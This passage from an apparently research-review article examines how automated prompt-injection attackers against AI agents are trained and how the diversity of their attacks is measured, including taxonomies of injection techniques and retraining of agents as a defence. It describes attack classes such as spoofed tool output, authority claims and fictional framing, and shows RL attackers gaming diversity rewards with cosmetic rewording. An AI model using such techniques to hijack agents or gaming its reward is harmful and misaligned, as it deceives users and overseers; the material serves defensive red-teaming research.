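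An attacker with a single template can therefore look varied just because the tester gave it varied goals. ADV-LLM, one of the trained attackers Song and colleagues compared, had an average embedding distance of 0.305 between attacks on different requests from AdvBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. After Song and colleagues removed the information that identified the request from the embeddings, the distance fell to 0.004. For their own attacker, the same correction lowered the distance only from 0.372 to 0.363.

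Tava's results suggest that removing the goal solves only part of the problem. Tava compared attacks on the same request, so differences in goal played no part. At the last checkpoint, two of the runs had kept almost the same share of their original spread in embeddings, 64% and 62%. In the first run, 79% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical. In the second, 32% did, and three other kinds of attack accounted for most of the rest. The spread in embeddings did not reflect this difference. The percentages for kinds of attack are rough, because an automated method assigned the labels and nobody checked them by hand.

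Counting near-duplicates has a similar limitation, because rewording one template can be enough to keep attacks below the similarity cutoff. Tava used a cutoff of 0.95, and the share of near-duplicates was still only between 13% and 21% by the end of training.

### What RL-Hammer did with a diversity reward

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker is rewarded for scoring well on these measures. They trained RL-Hammer with no diversity term, with each of the four measures separately, and with BLEU and embedding similarity together. In the table, lower similarity means higher measured diversity. The first row shows the attacker's goals as plain requests, before any rewriting.

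| Diversity term in training | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | LLM judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| LLM judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
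| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

The attacker improved greatly on whichever measure it was rewarded for, while losing at most three points of attack success. Rewarding low word overlap lowered BLEU from 0.56 to 0.02, about as low as for a list of unrelated requests. But embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, so by that measure the attacks became more alike.

Wen and colleagues then read the attacks and found that each attacker was still relying on one underlying strategy. The attacker rewarded for low BLEU had changed capital letters and swapped words. Changing capitals lowers the score because BLEU, as researchers usually compute it, treats the same word in capitals as a different word. The attacker with the embedding reward had put an unrelated random question in front of the same core injection. The question changed the subject of the text, and so its embedding,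 without changing how the injection worked.

Wen and colleagues print examples but don't count how many attacks used each trick, so we don't know how much real variety the rewards produced alongside the false variety. The table contains another sign of false variety. With BLEU and embedding similarity both in the reward, the attacks had an average embedding similarity of 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the plain requests. Attacks from one generator scored as less alike than a list of unrelated tasks, which is easier to explain by irrelevant padding than by many new strategies.

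Checking the attacks with a measure that the attacker didn't train on would have caught this for the attacker trained on BLEU, whose embedding similarity went up, but not for the attacker trained on embeddings. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the second attacker's attacks a similarity of 0.01, although the people who read them saw a single strategy. The irrelevant questions seem to have distorted the judge's score as well.

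Wen and colleagues found more variety between training runs than within them. Attackers trained with different random seeds, meaning different random choices during training, settled on different strategies. One used a polite, deferential tone, and another gave firm commands to drop the original task. A tester could therefore get some variety without a diversity term by training several attackers from scratch and pooling their attacks.

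This requires a full training run for each attacker, though, and the next run may not find anything new. Tava's three runs also used different seeds, and by the end all three relied more on fictional or hypothetical framing than on any other kind of attack, although to very different degrees.

### PISmith's entropy bonus

PISmith encourages variety without comparing attacks at all. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the attacker is about the next token as it writes:

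H = − Σ p · log p

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability the attacker gives to each. Entropy is zero when the attacker gives one token all the probability, and rises as the attacker spreads probability over more tokens.

Standard GRPO already rewards entropy indirectly, through a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Yin and colleagues keep the part of that penalty that rewards entropy and drop the part that pulls the attacker back towards the original model, which was not trained for prompt injection. Wen and colleagues had removed the whole penalty from RL-Hammer because it limited the attack's success.

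The bonus needs a limit. While successes are rare, an unlimited entropy bonus would take over and teach the attacker to write random text. PISmith therefore pays the bonus only while entropy is below 0.5. It also changes the bonus's weight β as the attacker's average success rate *s* rises:

β = 0.001 + 0.009 × (0.5 − s) / 0.5 when s is below 0.5

β = 0.001 when s is 0.5 or more

The weight is 0.01 when no attacks succeed, 0.0055 when a quarter succeed, and 0.001 once half do. Yin and colleagues want the attacker to search widely at first and then exploit what it has found.

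The entropy bonus makes PISmith a stronger attacker. Against the 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, the full system succeeded in 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks, compared with 9% without the bonus. Part of the gain also depends on a second change, which multiplies the advantage of a successful attack by up to five when successes are rare. Without this multiplier, the success rate was 57%. In PISmith's groups of 15, a single success would ordinarily get an advantage of about 3.7, and the multiplier raises this to about 16.7. The larger advantage helps the attacker learn from a rare success, but presumably also pushes the attacker harder towards the first strategy that works.

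In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the entropy bonus as a way of finding many strategies. The first is that the pressure to explore is weakest when the attacker has a successful strategy to repeat. The bonus's weight falls to a tenth of its maximum when half of the attacks succeed, even though a single strategy may account for all of those successes. This doesn't conflict with the aim of Yin and colleagues, who wanted to find strong attacks rather than cover many kinds, but it matters to a developer who wants to use PISmith's attacks as a sample of what a defence will face.

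The second weakness is that entropy measures uncertainty about tokens, and an attacker can vary its wording while always using the same strategy. Choosing between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% gives an entropy of about 0.5. With that entropy at every token, a 40-token injection would have the same total entropy as a choice among nearly 500 million equally likely texts, all of which could be paraphrases of one injection.

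### Why the cheapest difference wins

A simple calculation shows why an attacker would choose capital letters over a new strategy. Suppose that its current strategy always succeeds, and that a cosmetic change to the text earns a difference score of d₁. A new strategy would earn d₂ but succeeds only with probability *p*, because the attacker hasn't yet learned to use it well. The average rewards are

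cosmetic change: 1 + λ · d₁

new strategy: p · (1 + λ · d₂)

If the measure gives both changes the same score, the cosmetic change gets a higher average reward whenever *p* is below 1. Raising the weight λ can't help, because it adds more to the reward for the cosmetic change than to the average reward for the new strategy. BLEU comes close to this case, since changing capitals and wording was enough to bring the overlap almost to zero.

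Suppose instead that the measure is perfect, giving 0 to cosmetic changes and 1 to new strategies. A new strategy that works with probability p then gets a higher reward than the old one only if the weight λ is greater than (1 − p) / p. The weight has to exceed 1 if the strategy works half of the time, and 4 if it works a fifth of the time, which would make being different worth four times as much as succeeding. A good measure is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. The attacker also needs a way to practise a new strategy before it competes with the old one, and Rainbow Teaming's separate cells provide this.

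The calculation leaves out a lot, including GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the chance that an attacker stumbles on a new strategy that works immediately. But it fits what Wen and colleagues saw. Economists call the problem Goodhart's law: a measure that people use as a target tends to stop being a good measure. BLEU may be a fair guide to how varied a set of attacks is when the attacks were written without regard to BLEU. Once the attacker earns a reward for a low score, the score mainly reflects how easily the attacker can lower it.

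A tester could fix each measure as its faults appear, for example by ignoring capital letters or deleting irrelevant sentences before comparing texts. The attacker would then look for the next easiest change, and there are many ways to reword an instruction. He and colleagues object to measures of surface wording for this reason, and PIPETTE instead checks how well the strategies already found explain the way a new injection redirects the agent.

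## Can diversity be measured by strategy instead of wording?

A useful measure of strategy would stay the same when an attacker rewords an attack or gives it a new goal, and change when the attacker finds another way to make the agent comply. Formulas that compare two texts do this badly, so researchers have a language model read each attack and describe or label how it works. PIPETTE compares these descriptions with a list of strategies that it learns from earlier attacks. AutoPI, an attacker that also appeared in November 2026, uses a list that people wrote in advance.

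### Learning a dictionary of strategies

PIPETTE adapts a method that Dabas and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks. It starts with injections that have already succeeded against the undefended agent. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes one or more strategy records for each injection. Each record contains a short name, the words that carry the strategy, and an explanation of how those words redirect the agent. The model is instructed to leave out the attacker's goal and the surface wording, so account numbers and email addresses should have little influence on the comparison.

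Thousands of attacks produce many explanations of the same strategy in slightly different words, and some explanations that mix several strategies. He and colleagues therefore turn each explanation into an embedding, scale it to length 1, and apply sparse dictionary learning. This method looks for a small set of shared components that can approximately rebuild every vector in a collection. It solves

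minimise over D and Γ:  ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |γₖⱼ|,  with no column of D longer than 1

X has one column for each explanation. D is the dictionary, and each of its 32 columns is a component, which He and colleagues call a strategy primitive. The number γₖⱼ, an entry of Γ, is the amount of component k used to rebuild explanation j. The first term measures how far the rebuilt explanations are from the originals. The second adds up the sizes of all the amounts, which favours rebuilding each explanation from only a few components, and α sets the weight of this term. Without the limit on the components' length, making them very long and the amounts very small would avoid the penalty.

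Each component is a column of numbers, so the program finds the few original records that best rebuild it, and a language model uses those records to write a name and description. One component covers injections in which the attacker pretends the user's task is finished and then resets the agent's instructions. Another covers injections that present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list. A single injection could do both, and the method can represent it as a combination of the two components.

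When a new injection arrives, the small model writes its strategy records, and the program rebuilds each explanation x from the existing dictionary:

minimise over γ:  ½ ‖x − Dγ‖² + λ Σ |γₖ|

This calculation can give weight to loosely related components even when the strategy is new, so He and colleagues don't rely on it alone. They take the five components with the largest amounts and give their descriptions to a larger model, Qwen3-14B, along with the record and the injection. This model grades from 1 to 5 how completely the known components explain the way the injection redirects the agent. The Explainability Score (ES) puts the grade on a scale from 0 to 1, using a formula that He and colleagues give in the RETA paper:

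ES = (grade − 1) / 4

A score of 1 means the dictionary already explains the attack, and a score of 0 means it explains almost none of it. If an injection has several records, its score is the average of their scores.

The grader divides each record into parts and marks each part as critical or not. Critical parts count 2 and the others count 1. If the known components cover at least 95% of the total, the grade is 5. At least 85% gives a 4, at least 75% a 3, and at least 30% a 2. The grader then takes off a point if any critical part is not covered, but never goes below 1. For example, if a record has four parts, all critical, and the known components cover three of them, the coverage is 6 out of 8, or 75%. That gives a 3, which drops to a 2 because one critical part is not covered.

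### Rewarding what the dictionary can't explain

PIPETTE's attacker earns a coverage reward of

s × (1 − ES)

where s is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Injection | Grade | ES | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, and the dictionary explains little of it | 2 | 0.25 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
| Succeeds with a fully familiar strategy | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Fails | Any | Any | 0 |

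The factor s serves the same purpose as the threshold in *MJ*'s diversity term. RETA's version of the reward lacked s, so a failed injection could still be rewarded for being different.

The attacker also earns a reward for success, which has twice the weight of the coverage reward. As in *CoFiBreak*, the training program standardises each reward separately, here within groups of six injections.

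The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. If it never did, the attacker could find one strategy that the dictionary lacked and earn the reward for repeating it until training ended. If it built each new dictionary from only the latest attacks, older strategies would disappear and the attacker could earn the reward again by returning to them. PIPETTE therefore keeps the old records and adds new ones from successful injections with an ES below 0.5. This threshold excludes most rewordings of known strategies. Without it, thousands of copies of one strategy could take up most of the 32 components, because the first term of the dictionary objective adds up the errors on all the records.

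The attacker keeps earning the reward for a new strategy until the next rebuild. It writes 72 injections per step, so it could use the strategy up to 1,800 times before then. This may well help by giving the attacker time to practise the strategy.

In the RETA paper, He and colleagues tested whether a diversity reward changes what the attacker writes. They built a reference dictionary from static attacks and RL-Hammer's injections, kept it fixed, and measured how well it explained new injections (the ES) over five phases of training. Without the reward, the average ES rose from 0.797 to 0.860, so the attacks became more like those in the dictionary. With it, the average fell from 0.777 to 0.659, so the attacker moved away from known strategies, at least according to the kind of score it trained on.

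### Testing the dictionary on other people's attacks

An attacker can differ from its own past without finding anything that other attackers use. For PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested this with ChatInject, a set of attacks that imitate the markup separating speakers in a chat. For each attacker, they built a dictionary from the successful injections it had found by step 25, and did the same every 25 steps up to step 225. They measured how well each dictionary explained the ChatInject attacks. A high score is good because it means the attacker's own discoveries account for attacks from elsewhere.

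| Attacker | Average ES with Qwen3-4B as the target | Average ES with Llama-3.1-8B as the target |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Levels off near 0.20 | Levels off near 0.35 |
| PISmith | Flat or falling after the second dictionary | Flat or falling after the second dictionary |
| PIPETTE | Reaches about 0.60 | Reaches about 0.77 |

On the grader's scale, a score of 0.20 corresponds to an average grade of 1.8, and 0.60 to an average grade of 3.4. The number of successful attacks doesn't explain this large difference well. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE collected 8,299 successful injections, PISmith 7,132 and RL-Hammer 4,282, yet PISmith's score didn't keep rising as its collection grew.

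However, PIPETTE also trained on 12 pairs of user task and attack goal at each step, while the other two attackers trained on four. Training on more pairs might lead an attacker to more strategies, whatever its reward. Running PIPETTE with the coverage reward switched off and everything else unchanged would show how much the reward contributed.

PISmith's falling score also reveals a problem with the measure. Each dictionary includes all the injections from the one before, so the collection can't have lost any strategies. The score must therefore depend on how often each strategy appears as well as which ones appear. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies dominate the dictionary objective. If so, the test understates how many strategies a repetitive attacker has found. Removing near-duplicate records before building the dictionaries would give a fairer comparison.

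ChatInject is also only one family of attacks. An attacker that found ten good strategies could still get a low score if none of them involved chat markup. The results are good evidence that PIPETTE's attacker found strategies related to ChatInject that the other two missed, but they don't show how many strategies any of the three found.

### A list written in advance

Strategies can be counted if there is a fixed list of them. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of the ways to construct a prompt injection. It does not classify injections by what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model. They started from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its context, and asked what an attacker could change while keeping the request the same. This gave them six classes, which they divide into techniques and sub-techniques. The counts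 below are for the version that AutoPI uses.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Adding a step to the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | Faking the output of a tool | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read the text | Switching to another language | 8 | 29 |
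| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model acts | Presenting the request as fiction | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal | 3 | 18 |
| Total | | | 34 | 132 |

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, build an automated attack from this list. In each scenario, AutoPI first tries AgentDojo's standard attack. It then has a language model, Qwen3.6-35B, write a short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the definition and usually an example. Finally, it rewrites each failed injection up to three times, guided by a model's diagnosis of why it failed. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

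Coverage is the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one success anywhere in the benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis count the techniques found in each successful text, because the generating model doesn't always follow its instructions. Only 73% of the successful injections from the initial sweep contained the sub-technique that the model had been told to write. Claude Opus 5.5 labels each successful text in three separate calls, without being told which attacker wrote it, and a label counts if at least two calls agree.

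The table gives the results for AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before it attacks, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant models. The coverage figures for the rival attackers come from longer runs than their ASR figures, which favours them on coverage.

| Attacker | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques | ASR |
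|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard static attack | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10.4% |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 5 | 21 | 38 | Not run on all scenarios |
| AutoPI, initial sweep only | 6 | 26 | 54 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, full search | 6 | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but with ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. The three techniques that AutoPI's full search missed each worked for at least one of the other methods, so all 34 techniques succeeded against this model at least once. A developer who tested the model only with Climbing the Hill would have learned that it was easy to hijack, but not that 13 other techniques also worked.

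AutoPI's lead is smaller when every attacker contributes the same number of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. Many of AutoPI's 98 came from the standard attack that it tries first. In scenarios where that attack fails, its lead over PIMiner was larger, with 26.0 techniques to PIMiner's 20.8.

This comparison is somewhat circular, since AutoPI works through PIAtlas and the score counts PIAtlas techniques. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared embeddings of the injections after removing the goals. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's and PIMiner's injections were about equally varied according to one embedding model, and PIMiner's were more varied according to another. In the scenarios that the standard attack couldn't break, AutoPI's were more varied according to both models. These results support the claim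 that AutoPI finds varied attacks, but not the size of its lead in techniques.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. AutoPI's full search broke 6 of 97 scenarios, covering 5 classes, 9 techniques and 10 sub-techniques. Climbing the Hill broke 5 scenarios with 7 techniques, and the standard static attack alone broke 4. With so few successes, differences in coverage mean little. The other 25 techniques may still work against Haiku, because AutoPI tried them only with injections that one open model wrote.

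### Breaking more scenarios or finding more techniques

AutoPI can also skip the list and spend all its attempts rewriting the standard attack. With the same limit of 529 attempts on Qwen3.6-35B, rewriting alone broke 67.0% of scenarios but covered only 20 techniques, while the full search broke 42.9% and covered 31. Nearly all the successful rewrites kept some technique from the original attack. Rewriting alone had found all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, when the full search had found 24 and was still finding more.

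This trade depends on having a good attack to start from. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, AgentDojo's standard attack never worked. Rewriting it broke 12 scenarios, while the full search broke 14 and covered more classes. These margins are small, but they suggest that searching widely needn't reduce the attacker's successes when no strong attack is available.

Pengfei He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, found a similar trade-off with a system developed at Google. (A different He, Lipeng He, led the work on PIPETTE and RETA.) ASPIRE tests an agent with an Explore search, which looks for untested ways to influence the agent, and an Exploit search, which develops the ones that look promising. The results below are for AgentDojo's environments with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

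| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who compared only success rates would have chosen the Exploit search and found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The search was narrow partly because, in this test, it could work only on candidates that ASPIRE had identified before running any attacks.

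ASPIRE counts each successful combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment as a vulnerability, so its 81 vulnerabilities are not 81 separate strategies. One method that leads to two kinds of harm in each of three environments counts six times. This may be the right unit for a developer who has to fix the agent. In one case, ASPIRE hid an injection in the title of a Slack channel, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace. PIAtlas would ignore the unusual hiding place, because it classifies only how the text works. But ASPIRE's count doesn't show how many strategies a defence would have to resist.

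The choice of measure also affects how defences compare. PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with PIGuard's 12.5%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

Coverage can hide repetition, because one success counts as much as a thousand. ASPIRE therefore also measures how evenly its discoveries are spread over K types, using

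evenness = − Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where pₖ is the share that belongs to type k. Suppose that an attacker finds 100 vulnerabilities using ten methods. If each method accounts for ten of them, the evenness is 1. If one method accounts for 91 and the others for one each, it is 0.22, although coverage is ten methods in both cases. ASPIRE's evenness across methods was between 0.76 and 0.80 for all four models that He, Mitra and colleagues used as attackers. Across consequences, it ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the weaker model found a less balanced range of harms even though its methods were just as varied.

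### When the grader is wrong

Both approaches depend on how a language model interprets the attacks. He and colleagues say that nobody has checked PIPETTE's grader against human labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that writes the strategy records could also describe one strategy in two ways, or miss what is new about an attack. The grader receives the original injection as well as the record, so it may correct some of these mistakes.

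Small grading errors can have large effects in training. Suppose that all six injections in a group succeed with the same strategy, but the grader gives five of them a 5 and mistakenly gives the other a 4. That injection gets a coverage reward of 0.25 and the rest get 0. After standardisation, its advantage on this reward is about 2.24. A grade of 1 would have given it the same advantage, so the attacker learns as much from the error as from a real discovery. Random errors should partly cancel out over many groups, though.

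The attacker could also learn to cause such errors. Under the published rubric, a record with one familiar critical part and one unfamiliar minor part has a coverage of 2 out of 3, or 67%. This earns a grade of 2 and a reward of 0.75, the same as for the mostly new attack in the earlier table. An irrelevant detail could therefore raise the reward if it gets into the strategy record as a minor part. The instructions for writing records are meant to prevent this, and He and colleagues don't report that it happened. But RL-Hammer misled a similarity judge with irrelevant questions, so it would be worth having people read a sample of the injections that earned the most coverage reward.

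AutoPI's labels have been checked more. In the PIAtlas paper, Damianakis and Psounis compared a model's labels with those the first author had given 300 attacks without seeing the model's answers. They agreed closely, with an F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. For AutoPI's own labels, a single call to Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 0.89 for techniques. This check is weaker because an author reviewed only the labels on which trial runs disagreed, so a mistake that every run made would have counted as correct.

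Damianakis and Psounis argue that technique coverage is harder to game than text comparison, because changing capitalization or adding an irrelevant opening doesn't create a new technique. That may be slightly too strong, since PIAtlas lists altering characters and burying an instruction in noise as forms of obfuscation. But each technique counts only once toward the total, which limits how much an attacker gains by repeating a trick.

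A more serious weakness is that the labels record every technique that appears in a successful injection, whether or not it helped. AgentDojo's standard attack is a single template, yet it is credited with five techniques. An attacker rewarded for coverage could add a line of role-play to an injection that works without it, and the labellers would count role-play as a success. A tester could check for this by deleting the line and running the attack again. This weakness probably doesn't explain AutoPI's lead, because AutoPI has no such reward and the injections from its initial sweep averaged about two sub-techniques each, compared with five or six for its rivals.

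### Strategies that aren't on the list

Measuring diversity with a taxonomy misses any strategy that the taxonomy doesn't contain. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a "heuristic approximation" and treat their completeness as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. To support it, they compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but the earlier schemes also list only attacks that people had already noticed.

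The labelling rules can also hide a gap, because they put any injection that fits no other class into instruction manipulation, usually as a plain command. A new strategy could therefore go unnoticed in the most ordinary category. New techniques can be added to the list fairly easily, but a new class must have appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, among other conditions. This keeps the list stable enough to compare attackers, but the list will lag behind inventive attackers.

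Another gap is that AutoPI's sweep specifies one sub-technique at a time, while the typical attack in the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled uses three techniques. There are 8,646 possible pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 possible sets of three, far too many to try in every scenario. Covering the full list one sub-technique at a time would therefore leave most combinations untested, and a model that resists two techniques separately might still fail when an injection combines them.

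PIPETTE's dictionary can add a strategy that nobody has named, but only after an attack using it succeeds. The dictionary also has no fixed total, so nobody can say what share of all strategies it contains, and scores from two different dictionaries aren't directly comparable. A tester could use the two methods together. If the labellers call a successful injection a plain command, but a dictionary built from known techniques explains it badly, the injection may use a strategy that the taxonomy lacks, so a person should read it.

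## Does retraining on the attacks found make a defence hold against new ones?

Developers who find successful attacks on a model usually train the model on them, hoping it will also resist attacks nobody has found yet. Security engineers call this purple-teaming because it combines a red team, which attacks, with a blue team, which defends. If most of the collected attacks reword one strategy, the model may learn to resist that strategy and little else.

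### When more attacks don't help

He et al. found in a pilot experiment for RETA that retraining on discovered attacks can fail to protect a model against new ones. They took a training set of static attacks, added injections that RL-Hammer had found against Qwen3-4B, and fine-tuned the model on rewritten runs in which the agent behaved safely. They then tested it on attack families left out of the static set. On one of these, which uses the InjecAgent benchmark's wording, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% (108 of 420 cases) to 30.7% (129 of 420). They attribute the increase to mode collapse, because RL-Hammer's injections had clustered around two templates.

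The pilot shows that training on the combined set gave no protection against this family. It doesn't show what RL-Hammer's attacks contributed, because 25.7% is the ASR for the undefended model, not for a model trained on the static attacks alone. Damianakis and Psounis nevertheless cite the result as a case where adding the generated attacks to adversarial training raised ASR.

The same model also did better on the other families. Average ASR across all five fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the average for the other four fell from about 35% to about 17%. Those four include the two templates that RL-Hammer had converged on, so part of the improvement was on attacks that were no longer new to the model. A genetic search, which repeatedly rewrites its most promising injections, still hijacked the model in 16 of 40 cases, compared with 23 before training. Benign utility fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

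In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues compared collections of attacks more directly. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two undefended models on 560 training tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal, and kept every injection that worked. The table includes PIPETTE's own attacker, which also gets a reward for strategies not captured by its dictionary of earlier attacks.

| Attacker | Qwen3-4B: tasks broken | Qwen3-4B: attacks kept | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks broken | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks kept |
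|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 25.18% | 1,671 |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 27.32% | 1,783 |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 41.07% | 2,112 |

He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own actions and receives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

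They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One was the static attack ChatInject, and the other two were automated searches, TAP and a genetic search, with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst-case ASR, the highest of the three success rates, with the number of hijacked tasks in brackets.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
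|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith broke twice as many of Qwen3-4B's training tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied 67% more attacks. Yet when Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning, it was easier to hijack after training on PISmith's attacks than on RL-Hammer's. The same was true in both Llama settings. The only exception was Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, which was harder to hijack after training on PISmith's attacks.

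The result in "three of four settings" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The security journalist Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, restates the largest gap as 19 hijacked tasks against 11 and calls the test small. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. In the other three settings, the gap is only one or two tasks. The Llama settings also provide little evidence about the effect of the number of attacks, because PISmith supplied only 112 more than RL-Hammer.

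A difference in capability between the two trained models may also explain part of the largest gap. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-4B trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 53. An agent that gets worse at using its tools will also get worse at carrying out the attacker's task. The results are therefore good evidence that training on thousands of extra attacks can fail to improve a defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

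### What more varied attacks added

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. Across those settings, attackers hijacked 15 of 160 tasks after training on PIPETTE's attacks, 33 after training on RL-Hammer's and 43 after training on PISmith's. The same 40 tasks appear in each setting, so these are not 160 separate tests.

PIPETTE's collection was also the largest on both models, so quantity could explain some of the improvement, though this doesn't fit the Qwen3-4B results well. There, PIPETTE broke 395 of the training tasks and PISmith 385, and PIPETTE's collection was only 16% larger. Yet training on PIPETTE's collection instead of PISmith's reduced the number of hijacked test tasks from 19 to 8 with reinforcement learning, and from 5 to 1 with supervised fine-tuning. Going from RL-Hammer's collection to PISmith's added many more attacks without a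 comparable benefit.

On Llama, the number of tasks broken is a more serious rival explanation. PIPETTE broke 230 training tasks there, compared with 153 for PISmith and 141 for RL-Hammer. Training on attacks against more tasks may make a model more robust even if the attacks all use the same few strategies.

The attackers differed in other ways too, including the number of tasks in each training step. He and colleagues first fine-tuned PIPETTE's attacker on some of AgentDojo's weaker static attacks, and they don't describe doing this for the others. To isolate the effect of strategy, they could have drawn the same number of attacks from each collection, spread over the same training tasks, and trained a model on each sample.

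In the RETA paper, He and colleagues compared two runs of RL-Hammer that differed only in whether they used the diversity reward. They divided each run into five phases of 50 steps, trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the attacks from each phase, and tested each copy with ChatInject.

| Attacker's reward | ChatInject ASR after training on the first phase's attacks | ChatInject ASR after training on the last phase's attacks |
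|---|---|---|
| Success only | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Success and diversity | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The trends fit the theory. Later attacks became slightly less useful for training without the diversity reward and much more useful with it. But the final result with the reward only equalled the first result without it. The starting value of 50.0% is also strange, because ChatInject succeeded in only 46.2% of cases against the undefended model. Training on the first phase's attacks had apparently given no protection, which left a lot of room for improvement. With one run of each kind, part of the fall from 50.0% could be due to chance.

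A developer would also normally train on the attacks from all the phases together, whereas the experiment measures how useful each phase was by itself. This gives evidence about mode collapse but doesn't show how much the reward improves the finished defence.

Another comparison from the same paper shows that training on a fixed set of weak attacks may achieve little. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning either on static attacks alone or on the varied attacks that RETA's attacker had found.

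| Training attacks | Static attacks left out of training | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Static attacks | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| RETA's attacks | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |

Training on static attacks protected only three of the 40 tasks from the genetic search, and it reduced the agent's ordinary successes by more than a quarter. Training on RETA's attacks did far better on all three measures. But RETA's attacks differed from the static ones in strength as well as variety. The static attacks had succeeded only 6% to 17% of the time against the undefended model, so they may simply have been too easy.

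The last row may also contain an error. Its ASR of 4.19% on static attacks and the corresponding utility under attack of 51.2% are identical to the paper's figures for a different model, one fine-tuned with written reasoning. The two models' other results differ, so these figures may have been copied into the wrong place. Even if they were, the genetic search result would still support the same conclusion.

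### What the training costs in ordinary tasks

A model can avoid attacks by doing less, so the next table gives benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks for the models in He and colleagues' comparison.

| Model and training method | No training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
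| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

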